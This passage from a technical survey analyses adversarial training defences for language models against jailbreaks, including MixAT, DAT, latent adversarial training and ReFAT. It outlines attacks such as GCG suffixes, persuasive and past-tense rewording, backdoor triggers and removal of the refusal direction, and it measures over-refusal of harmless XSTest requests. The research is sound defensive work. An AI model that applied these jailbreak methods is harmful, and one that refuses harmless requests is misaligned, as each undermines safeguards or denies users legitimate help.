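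The table shows results on 40 HarmBench requests before and after continuous training. The attack columns give the ASR in per cent, and the next column gives the percentage of the 40 harmless commands that the model answered. AutoDAN is a search that evolves readable jailbreaks.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless, answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
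| Phi-3-Mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 | 6.3 → 6.0 |

Training on embedding shifts protected the models against optimised text not seen in training. It protected Phi-3-Mini and Mistral 7B much less against PAIR. Similar training on unshifted requests left the GCG success rate almost unchanged on the two models tested, so the benefit came from the shifts rather than the extra fine-tuning.

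Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a variant, CAPO, that needs no retain set. It builds on a relative of DPO and compares the trained model with the original one. Let g be the logarithm of the odds of refusing rather than complying on the shifted request, and g₀ the same quantity for the original model on the plain request. The loss is

(g − g₀ − 1/(2β))²,

which is smallest when the difference reaches a fixed target. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so training aims to multiply the odds of refusing by about 7.4 and gains nothing by going further. On Phi-3-Mini, CAPO reduced the success rate of all three attacks in the table to zero, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless commands.

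Continuous training and CAPO need much less computation than R2D2, but estimates of the difference vary. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes through the model for R2D2, 234,000 for continuous training and 553,000 for CAPO, and conclude that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation as either method. Their count assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would reduce the ratio for CAPO to about 75. The difference in processor time was smaller still. For Zephyr 7B, *MixAT* (2025) reports 6 hours 40 minutes on two A100s for continuous training, about a tenth of R2D2's processor-hours.

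### Combining rewordings with embedding shifts

Mixed adversarial training (MixAT) adds embedding shifts to requests that another language model has already reworded. The rewordings come from a method called PAP, which uses 40 strategies of persuasion and costs less than a dollar per training run. For each batch of training examples, MixAT shifts the embeddings of either the reworded requests or the plain ones, with equal probability. The permitted changes become

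T(x) = {x′ + δ : x′ is a rewording of x and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

In the toy model, this would mean starting the search from several distant points instead of always from the original request. *MixAT* reports that, on real prompts, a shifted rewording was less similar to the plain request than either a rewording or a shift alone, and closer to the prompts GCG produces.

They tested each method on 40 HarmBench requests, sent directly and under six kinds of attack. The table gives selected results for Zephyr 7B, in per cent.

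| Training | PAP, ASR | PAIR, ASR | GCG, ASR | Best-of-all ASR | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Continuous | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Rewordings only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

R2D2 and continuous training each stopped GCG almost completely, but an attacker who tried every method could still break at least 70% of the requests. Training on rewordings alone had the opposite weakness, protecting better against rewordings than against GCG. MixAT, which combines rewordings with embedding shifts, removed most of both weaknesses. Alternating between the two without combining them did somewhat worse, and an attacker who tried every method broke 22.5% of the requests.

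Small differences in this table mean little, because with 40 requests a measured rate of 15% is compatible with true rates from about 7% to 29%. The PAIR figures are particularly unstable. *MixAT* reports that PAIR succeeded 42.5% of the time against continuous training and 7.5% against R2D2, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues reported 10% and 60% on Zephyr. PAIR uses a second language model to write the attacks, so its strength can vary greatly between studies.

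MixAT also made larger models more robust, but it increased over-refusal much more than it did on Zephyr. The table gives the best-of-all ASR and the share of XSTest's harmless requests answered, both in per cent.

| Model | ASR, untrained | ASR, continuous | ASR, MixAT | XSTest, untrained | XSTest, continuous | XSTest, MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
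| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

After MixAT, these models refused more than half of the XSTest requests that look harmful but are harmless. The embedding shifts appear to be largely responsible, since the same models answered 72% to 92% of these requests after training on rewordings alone. MT-Bench scores also fell by 15 to 23 points out of 100, although MMLU accuracy fell by about two points at most. *MixAT* claims the best balance between robustness and usefulness, which is fair if usefulness means scores on multiple-choice benchmarks, but much harder to defend for a service whose users ask harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

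MixAT stores its changes in a small set of added weights, so developers can adjust the balance between robustness and usefulness after training by multiplying these weights by a constant before adding them to the model. On Zephyr, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness, while constants above 1 led to severe over-refusal.

The repeated search contributes a good deal to MixAT's success. When the researchers instead generated every attack in advance against the original model, the best-of-all ASR roughly doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. (For Zephyr, the paper gives both 12.5% and 15%, a difference of one request.) Training on fixed attacks amounts to data augmentation, so this comparison is fairly direct evidence that searching against the current model helps.

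The researchers estimate that training Zephyr 7B costs $11 with MixAT, $20 with continuous training and $192 with R2D2. MixAT cost less than continuous training because it ran for 300 steps instead of 760, although each step took longer. Including GCG suffixes in a tenth of the training raised MixAT's cost to $80.

### Should protection against embedding shifts transfer to text?

Continuous training does not cover every possible change of wording. Replacing one token with another is an embedding shift, but the shifts permitted in training are far too short to do this. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 28 times the limit used for Mistral 7B. Shifts also cannot add tokens, as a suffix does. Almost none of the shifted inputs in training correspond to real text.

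If protection transfers, it must be because of how the model processes its input. An embedding shift and a text suffix may disturb the model's activations in similar ways, so a model that has learned to withstand one may also withstand the other. Latent adversarial training applies this reasoning more directly by disturbing the inner layers.

Xhonneux and colleagues found some support for this. Across several versions of Gemma 2B, resistance to embedding shifts and resistance to GCG correlated at 0.99. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that only about four versions were compared. The correlation also concerns GCG alone, and the *MixAT* results show that a model can resist optimised suffixes but still resist rewording poorly. An embedding shift stays close to the original wording, so it is unsurprising that training on such shifts prepares a model poorly for a request in entirely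 different words.

A theoretical argument for transfer comes from Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study a simplified transformer with linear attention. Its prompt contains N worked examples of a linear relationship, and it has to predict the next value. During training, an attacker shifts the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. During testing, the attacker instead changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ, which stands in for adding a harmful suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the trained model's worst-case error is at most

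O((1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)) + O(1),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε in training lowers this limit. Protection against embedding shifts therefore does transfer to changes in the input, at least in this model.

In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, ε² appears inside a matrix inverse, so for a fixed embedding matrix the prediction shrinks towards zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is immune to attack but useless, and the O(1) term allows for its error. The equivalent in a chat model would be to refuse every request. The proof also requires that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the input, and it does not address whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

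Fu and Wang then applied continuous training to six real models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. GCG's success rate fell on all six, from between 11% and 85% to between 3% and 24%. PAIR's rate also fell on all six, which is better than the earlier results on Phi-3-Mini and Mistral would suggest. But usefulness fell sharply. A judge model preferred Mistral 7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 91% of the time before training and 16% afterward. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 91% to 77%.

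Fu and Wang's theory suggests that an embedding matrix gives the best protection when its singular values are neither very large nor very small, so they added a penalty on the variance of these values. With the penalty, Vicuna 7B's preference rate after training was 65%, compared with 37% without it, and its GCG success rate was 16%, compared with 13%. Llama 3.1 8B's preference rate was lower with the penalty, at 30% compared with 46%. These comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect, because Fu and Wang also reduced the weight on the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could preserve usefulness by itself. Changing the strength of the penalty made little consistent difference, so the experiments support the theory only weakly.

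### Model size and suffix length

Larger models are not reliably easier to protect. Mazeika and colleagues found no relationship between size and robustness within six families of models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families. They conclude that training data and methods matter more. Vega and colleagues cite a study by Howe and colleagues (2024) that found larger models generally safer against GCG and random suffixes, with many exceptions. Among the four models trained with MixAT, which came from three families, the largest had the lowest best-of-all ASR and the second smallest had the highest, so size alone can't explain the order.

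The cost of training with MixAT grows roughly in proportion to model size, at least up to 32 billion parameters. It was about $11 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $53 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Including a small share of GCG attacks raised the cost for Qwen2.5 14B from $30 to $243.

Theory and experiment partly agree on suffix length. In Fu and Wang's formula, the part of the error limit that depends on the attack grows in proportion to M, the number of altered examples. They also cite a proof by Fu and colleagues (2025) that training with very few altered examples can produce strong robustness, which suggests that developers can train on short suffixes and still protect against longer ones. R2D2 resisted random strings twice as long as its training suffixes. But a model that refuses any request followed by gibberish would also resist them, so tests of longer suffixes need to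 include harmless requests with the same strings attached.

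## Generating natural variants of harmful requests for adversarial training

Continuous training and MixAT search for the worst change to a request, but they start from a small, fixed set of requests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* argues that this narrow starting point explains why past-tense and translated requests still succeed, even though an attacker can find them without a search. It proposes distributional adversarial training (DAT), in which a second language model generates many new requests that would lead to a given harmful answer, and continuous training then runs on those requests.

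### The coverage error and the search error

Ideally, training would make a model safe on every harmful request that people might send. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss after a search has found the worst shift to request x, where y is the harmful answer. The population risk is the average of ℓ over all natural harmful requests. Nobody can compute it, so developers minimise the empirical risk, the average of ℓ over their training set.

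A low empirical risk can be misleading for two reasons. The search may miss the worst shift near a training request, leaving the model weaker there than its loss suggests (search error). The training requests may also leave out phrasings that people use (coverage error). Searching more thoroughly around the same requests reduces only search error.

After training, the toy model from the previous section refused the harmful request at (1, 1) even when an attacker shifted it by 0.5. Suppose the same request in the past tense lies at (−0.5, 1). With c = 3.5, its score is 3 × (−0.5) + 4 × 1 − 3.5 = −1, so the model answers it. The two requests are 1.5 apart, so a search limited to shifts of up to 0.5 from the first never reaches the second.

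The paper also distinguishes between data-specific and model-specific attacks. A data-specific attack is a request that would naturally precede a harmful answer in human text. It tends to work on many models because they all learned from much the same text. A model-specific attack, such as a GCG suffix, exploits a quirk of one model and transfers poorly to others. Continuous training mostly addresses model-specific attacks, and the generated requests are meant to supply data-specific ones for training.

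### Working backwards from a harmful answer

DAT starts with a harmful answer and generates requests that could have led to it. This is hard for most language models because they write from left to right, and the request comes before the answer. DAT therefore uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. The model keeps the answer fixed and fills in the blank request.

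They took the 100 harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training split, each with a compliant answer, and had the diffusion model LLaDA-8B generate 1,000 candidate requests for each. In similar sets that *Adversarial Self-Distillation* made with LLaDA, 97% to 98% of the requests for each behaviour were distinct, but just over 1% were blank. Because the candidates vary in quality, the researchers sent every one to the model they were about to train and scored its answers with StrongREJECT. They kept the 16 highest-scoring requests per behaviour, or 1,600 in all. Each model trained this way must first generate 100,000 answers, all of which have to be scored before training starts.

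Continuous training then runs on the 1,600 requests, with the objective

L = E over y and x of [ max over δ of ( log p(y | x + δ) − log p(r | x + δ) ) ] + λ · E over u of [ KL( p₀(· | u) ‖ p(· | u) ) ],

where y is a harmful answer, x is a request generated from it, δ is a shift to the request's embeddings and r is a refusal. The last term is the retain term. For ordinary prompts u from UltraChat, it measures how far the trained model's token probabilities p have moved from the original model's, p₀, and λ sets how heavily that counts.

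The researchers also removed continuous training's limit on the length of each shift and its thresholds on the loss terms. Only the number of search steps, 20 for Llama-3 8B and 40 for Qwen2.5 14B, restricts the attack. They made the same changes to the continuous training they used for comparison, so its results are not those of the original method.

### A bound on the gap in risk

Training on generated requests makes sense only if they resemble natural ones, and the paper gives a theorem that makes this precise. Suppose that ℓ always lies between −M and M. For each harmful answer, compare the distribution of natural requests with the distribution that the generator produces. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of requests. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If this distance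 averages at most ε over harmful answers, then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε,

where R_pop is the population risk and R_diff is the same average over generated requests.

For any one answer, the averages of a quantity between −M and M under two distributions differ by at most 2M times the distance between the distributions. Averaging this inequality over all harmful answers proves the bound.

With M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 0.2, so a model with an average loss of −0.7 on generated requests would average between −0.9 and −0.5 on natural ones. If the generator is so poor that ε = 1, the bound permits a gap of 2. Losses range only from −1 to 1, so the bound would hold for any model and guarantee nothing.

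The paper does not estimate ε for LLaDA, and ε could easily be large. Under total variation, two requests that differ by one token count as entirely different, so a generator that added a stray token to most requests would have a distance close to 1.

Even a small ε would not rule out the failures that motivate the method. Suppose 2% of natural harmful requests are in the past tense, and the generator never produces these but is otherwise perfect. Then ε is 0.02 and the risks differ by at most 0.04, yet the model might answer every past-tense request. The bound applies to an average over natural requests, but an attacker can send only the kind that works.

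The experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions. Training uses 16 filtered requests per behaviour, whereas R_diff is an average over everything the generator might produce. The loss also has no finite bound M, because log p(y | x + δ) can fall without limit and the researchers removed the thresholds that had limited it. The theorem is therefore a reason to want a good generator, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained models.

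### DAT against earlier defences

The researchers tested DAT on 100 JailbreakBench requests, none of them among the training behaviours. The table gives the percentage of requests each attack broke. "Random changes" means 1,000 versions of each request with scrambled words, altered capitals and other character noise. "Plain" means the unchanged request, sampled 1,000 times, and "diffusion" means 1,024 requests generated from harmful answers, as in DAT's training. PAIR had 20 steps per request. The comparison also includes latent adversarial training and a method called circuit breakers, which disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. The MixAT models are the versions also trained on GCG suffixes.

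| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Plain | Diffusion | Best-of-all ASR | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, untrained | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
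| Diffusion requests, no search | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Continuous | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| MixAT | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

DAT has by far the lowest best-of-all attack success rate on both models, at 36% on Llama and 18% on Qwen, compared with 77% and 75% for MixAT. The gaps of 41 and 57 points are too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests.

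Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from its results on the diffusion attack. Without that attack, the best-of-all ASR on Llama would be 8% to 18% for DAT, 4% to 10% for MixAT and 13% to 17% for continuous training, depending on how much the other attacks overlap in the requests they break. On Qwen, DAT (5% to 8%) and MixAT (5% to 7%) would be almost the same, and only continuous training would be clearly worse. The diffusion attack also explains MixAT's poor result here. *MixAT* reports a best-of-all ASR below 20% on its own attacks, none of which uses a diffusion model.

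The comparison with continuous training is not fully controlled. According to the paper, all the trained models had the same number of updates and the same optimiser settings, but the settings it lists differ. On Llama, continuous training had twice DAT's learning rate and batch size, and a little over half its weight on the retain term. On Qwen, continuous training had half as many search steps. These differences are unlikely to explain the drop from 88% to 32% on the diffusion attack, but they could easily explain the smaller differences on other attacks.

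### What DAT costs in wrongly refused requests

Llama answered 66.0% of XSTest's 250 harmless requests before DAT and 46.4% afterwards, so it wrongly refused 49 more. Qwen fell from 74.8% to the same 46.4%, wrongly refusing 71 more. Continuous training caused the same increase in wrongful refusals as DAT on Llama. On Qwen, DAT caused a larger increase than continuous training but a smaller one than MixAT. The 67.2% for circuit breakers is not comparable, because that method's training data included XSTest.

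*Adversarial Self-Distillation* tested the released Qwen model and found that DAT had raised its refusals of XSTest's harmless questions about historical events from none to 14 out of 25. This matters because DAT is meant to stop past-tense attacks, and a model that refuses most questions about the past would resist those attacks for the wrong reason.

General knowledge declined much less. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy stayed at about 64% and Qwen's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%. Qwen's accuracy fell more on the ARC tests of school science, from 86.2% to 81.6% on the easier test and from 61.9% to 58.4% on the harder one.

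Developers can trade robustness against helpfulness by changing the weight on the retain term or the number of search steps. When these settings were varied on Llama, DAT resisted the diffusion attack better than continuous training and MixAT did at every level of XSTest compliance tested. The paper does not plot the same trade-off for the other attacks.

### Which parts of the method matter

The experiment that leaves out one half of the method supports the distinction between coverage and search well. When Llama models were trained on the diffusion requests without embedding shifts, the diffusion attack succeeded on only 23% of requests, but random changes still succeeded on 88%. Continuous training on the original requests had the reverse effect, with the diffusion attack succeeding on 88% and random changes on none. DAT combines the two and did well against both attacks, at 32% and 0%.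 Each half alone had a best-of-all ASR of 88%, so neither makes up for the absence of the other.

Using more variants of each behaviour also helped. As the number rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of the diffusion attack on Llama fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at around 40%. In the main results, the success rate with 16 variants was 32%. The model there answered somewhat more harmless requests, which probably explains the difference.

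This trend shows that 16 examples represent a generator's output better than one does. The paper presents it as evidence for the theorem, but the theorem concerns how closely the generator matches natural requests, which drawing more samples doesn't change. The source of the requests may matter more than their number. A single generated request per behaviour already gave 54%, compared with 88% for continuous training on the original requests, though the two models differed slightly in over-refusal.

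In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on the best 16 of 1,000 candidates per behaviour and another on the worst 16. When the two models complied equally often with harmless requests, the diffusion attack succeeded on 22% of requests against the first and 61% against the second. The paper concludes that training requests must be natural language that is likely to lead to harm.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The filter ranks candidates by how well they work on the model about to be trained, not by whether a person might have written them. The lowest-ranked candidates presumably include blank, garbled and harmless text, which would teach a model little whether or not naturalness matters. The experiment therefore shows that successful attacks make better training data than failed ones. Showing that naturalness matters would require comparing natural and unnatural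 requests that work equally well.

### Testing on the generator used in training

DAT's main advantage is against requests from the kind of generator that wrote its training data. *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, which used the same attack design, generated both the training and the test requests with LLaDA. The harmful behaviours differ between training and test, so DAT models have not just memorised topics. But like the past-tense fine-tuning experiment, the test shows only that a model has learned to resist one source of rewording.

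The DAT paper opens by citing past-tense rewriting and translation as simple attacks that defeat earlier methods, but it reports no tests of either, even in its appendices. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* also cites the past-tense attack but omits it when re-testing the released models. It is therefore unknown whether DAT withstands the attacks that motivated it.

Generating requests from a fixed harmful answer may not help much with translated requests. If the answer is in English, a natural request for it is nearly always in English too, so a faithful generator would seldom produce one in Yoruba or Tajik. Developers could instead start from harmful answers in other languages, if the generator works well in those languages. The effect on past-tense requests is harder to predict, because the same English answer could follow a question about the past or the present. An easy first check would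 be to count the past-tense requests among the 1,600 training examples.

PAIR is the attack in the table most like ordinary rewording, and the results against it are encouraging but limited. DAT cut PAIR's success rate from 30% to 8% on Llama and from 45% to 0% on Qwen, while MixAT cut it to 3% and 2%. These success rates may be underestimates, because PAIR succeeded far more often against both DAT models in the later re-test, which used its own version of the attack.

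MixAT trains mostly on persuasive rewordings by a language model, which are natural in the ordinary sense, yet the diffusion attack still succeeds against it 77% of the time. The paper suggests that MixAT fails because its training relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG, but the diffusion attack may be testing something other than resistance to natural phrasing. The diffusion requests transferred between models better than GCG suffixes or random changes, and were more varied than either. These results fit the claim that the requests are data-specific, but they don't show that the requests resemble what people write.

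A fairer test would train on requests from one generator and attack with requests from another. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses this design to compare methods of generating attacks. For each method, it fine-tunes a model to refuse that method's prompts, then measures how often every other method's prompts succeed. Testing DAT this way would require only a few more sources of requests, such as tense changes, translations and paraphrases by an ordinary language model, along with harmless requests rewritten in the same ways.

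*CHASE* (2026) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests, then trains a defender on the rewrites. A control experiment replaced the rewrites with prompts from PAIR and kept everything else the same. The PAIR-trained defender resisted PAIR well, but its average reduction in success rate across attacks was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the defender trained on the learned rewrites. The gap was largest on AutoDAN, TAP and persuasive rewordings. Testing only on PAIR would have missed this weakness. The result also supports the broader idea behind DAT, because changing only the training attacks made a large difference.

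### Other ways to widen the training set

Models other than diffusion models can also generate varied requests. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, to train a generator to produce each attack with probability proportional to its reward. The generator therefore keeps producing many different high-scoring attacks, while ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the highest-scoring one. The generated prompts then served as data for safety fine-tuning.

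*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning, and the attacker came to rely on a small set of framings. The defender then did poorly against the human-written DAN jailbreaks, and the paper suggests the narrow training attacks as a possible reason. Rewarding variety among individual tokens changed the wording a little but left the strategy the same. LLaDA's output cannot narrow in this way because its weights stay fixed throughout DAT. For the same reason, LLaDA cannot adapt as the defended model improves, so DAT relies on the embedding search to adapt the attacks.

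Developers can also make better use of the requests they already have. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, gave more weight to the examples on which the current model does worst. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average adversarial loss with

τ log E[ exp(ℓ / τ) ],

plus a term that limits how far the weights can move from equality. An example with loss ℓ then gets a weight proportional to exp(ℓ / τ). With τ = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get 12% and 88% of the weight. A larger τ brings the weights closer to equal, and WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

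Reweighting helped most where the original method had left many weaknesses. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the average ASR of CAPO, the variant of continuous training that needs no retain set, from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr 7B, it lowered MixAT's average ASR from 1.25% to zero. One version of reweighting brought the ASR on Llama-3 8B to zero after continuous training, but the model then answered only 65% of 40 simple harmless requests. These averages cover plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not changes of tense or translation. WARDEN can't fix gaps in the training set's coverage, because it can't increase the weight of a phrasing that isn't there.

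## Training on the model's internal activations

People can word a harmful request in endless ways, and no search or generator covers them all. But many of those wordings may produce a few similar internal states in the model. If so, developers could train on those states directly, and the protection would extend to wordings nobody has thought of.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) pushes a model's activations towards a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse anyway. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the main internal signal for refusal and trains the model to refuse without it. Circuit breakers alter the activations that accompany harmful text so that the model can no longer continue the text. Activation consistency training only trains the model to process an altered version of a request as it already processes the plain one.

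### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the refusal direction, which Wang and colleagues later compared across languages and which ReFAT removes during training. In symbols, it is

d = (average of a over harmful requests) − (average of a over harmless requests),

where a is the activation vector at one layer and token position. Every layer and position gives a candidate. The researchers keep the one that best stops refusals when they remove it and best causes them when they add it, with the least effect on other behaviour. With d̂ as d scaled to length 1, the two operations are

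a′ = a − (a · d̂) d̂ (removal) and a′ = a + α d̂ (addition),

where α sets the strength.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested whether jailbreaks work by weakening this signal. They attacked Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates, using 400 HarmBench requests. For the attacks that succeeded, they measured how the average activation had shifted from its value on the plain request. All four attacks shifted it partly in the opposite direction to d, much more than chance would explain. When the researchers reset the component along d to its usual level for plain harmful requests as the model processed the jailbreak, most of the attacks stopped working.

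This is good evidence that very different attacks have something in common inside the model, but weaker evidence that they share nothing else. Adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it could block an attack that had worked in some other way.

Later work also questions whether a single direction is enough to account for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of its test sets. It treats adding or removing these directions as a test of whether they are relevant to refusal, not as proof that they cause it.

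### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) follows the same two steps as continuous adversarial training, but shifts the activations in the model's inner layers instead of the embeddings at its input. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose these layers in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* because models represent more abstract features there. Shifting one such feature might reproduce the effects of many different changes of wording.

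In earlier versions of LAT, the search looked for any shift that made the right answer less likely. Sheshadri and colleagues made it look for a shift that produces a particular harmful answer c in place of a refusal r. In outline, the search finds the δ that minimises

−log p(c | a(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(r | a(x) + δ)),

where a(x) stands for the activations on the request x. The update then holds δ fixed, swaps the two answers, and adjusts the weights to minimise

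−log p(r | a(x) + δ) − log(1 − p(c | a(x) + δ)).

The search shifts activations only on the request, not on the answer. It shifts layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the size of the shift in each. The model also trains on ordinary UltraChat conversations, which preserve its other behaviour.

The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B as percentages. Training for the LAT model also included embedding shifts. AutoPrompt is an older method of searching for token strings. "Many-shot" means filling the prompt with examples of compliance and adding a GCG string.

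| Training | PAIR | Supplied opening | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot | Harmless, answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 100 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 100 | 63.9 |
| Embedding shifts and LAT | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 99.8 | 61.3 |

Extra refusal training without any shifts accounts for most of the improvement on four of the five attacks. The shifts mattered most for PAIR, which refusal training alone had made more successful. The Llama-3 experiment did not test embedding shifts without LAT, so we can't tell from it how much the inner layers contributed. On Llama-2 7B, where that comparison was made, combining the two gave the best average robustness. The absolute rates are probably too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge flagged were harmless.

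Training with LAT took about nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as refusal training, or more than 700 times as many as LAT. R2D2 used about 36 times as much measured processor time as LAT.

GPT-4 wrote the harmless requests in the table in the style of the harmful training requests. Estimates of over-refusal on XSTest disagree. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* reported that Llama-3 8B answered 66.0% of XSTest requests without LAT and 44.4% with it. Yu and colleagues reported 97.2% without LAT and 98.0% with it on 100 of the requests. Their judges were models trained to assess whether an answer is safe. Since a refusal is safe, these judges may have missed many refusals, which makes the first pair of figures more believable.

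Some of the best evidence that LAT works on unfamiliar inputs comes from an experiment on backdoors. A backdoor is a phrase that someone has trained a model to treat as a signal to answer harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with different backdoors and trained them to be harmless, leaving the trigger phrases out of the training data. DPO alone left the backdoors largely working, while DPO with LAT made the answers much safer for all five triggers. On one model, the average safety score of answers to prompts containing the trigger rose from −10.1 to −4.3 with DPO and to 2.5 with DPO and LAT.

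The training protected less completely against rewording. Sheshadri and colleagues found the trained Llama-3 model fairly difficult to break by hand, but a friendly question framed as history schoolwork succeeded. That question is similar to the past-tense attack, which none of their six automated tests resembled.

### How latent training changes the refusal direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that LAT concentrated the refusal signal in fewer directions in Llama-2 7B and made it easier to remove. One might expect the reverse, because LAT disturbs activations during training. The study compared the ordinary chat model with two further-trained versions, one with embedding shifts and one with an earlier form of LAT that shifts only the fourth layer's activations.

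For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the researchers computed the difference in activations at layer 14 and measured how much of the variation lay along each of a few main directions. The first two directions accounted for about 54% and 20% in the LAT model, 49% and 5% in the ordinary model, and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. LAT had concentrated more of the variation in two directions, mostly by increasing the second direction's share.

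Abbas and colleagues then computed each model's refusal direction, removed it and sent the model 520 harmful requests. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of them, the ordinary model 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The LAT and ordinary models are too close to rank, but the embedding-trained model clearly did better. Removing the LAT model's direction from the other two models also reduced their refusals more than removing either of the other directions did.

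Only someone with access to a model's weights can remove a direction from it, so this weakness matters mainly for open models. The study shows that training against shifts in activations can leave a model dependent on a signal that is easy to find, but it isn't evidence that LAT fails against changes of wording. It covers one small model and one form of LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues' version, which uses four layers and a specific harmful target, may behave differently.

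### Refusal feature adversarial training

ReFAT trains the model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed from its activations, so it doesn't need to search for a disturbance. This should help if jailbreaks work by weakening that direction.

Suppose that activations have two dimensions, and that the average is (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is then d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so d̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the activation a = (6, 3) has a component along d̂ of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Removing it gives

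a′ = (6, 3) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8),

whose component along d̂ is zero. Whatever still distinguishes this request from a harmless one must lie in the part that remains, and the model has to learn to use it.

The training loss is

L = −q log p(r | a′(x)) − (1 − q) log p(r | a(x)) − log p(y | u),

where q is the probability of removing the direction for a given harmful request x, r is a refusal, and u is an ordinary request with its answer y. The refusal direction moves as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They leave it in place when the trained model is in use.

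The example also shows that a model could learn a shortcut, refusing whenever the component along d̂ is unnaturally low. Harmless requests keep their component, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, while the altered harmful requests have a component of zero. Setting the harmful requests' component to the harmless average instead would remove this difference. Yu and colleagues tried that in early experiments, but found that it slowed training and improved the results little.

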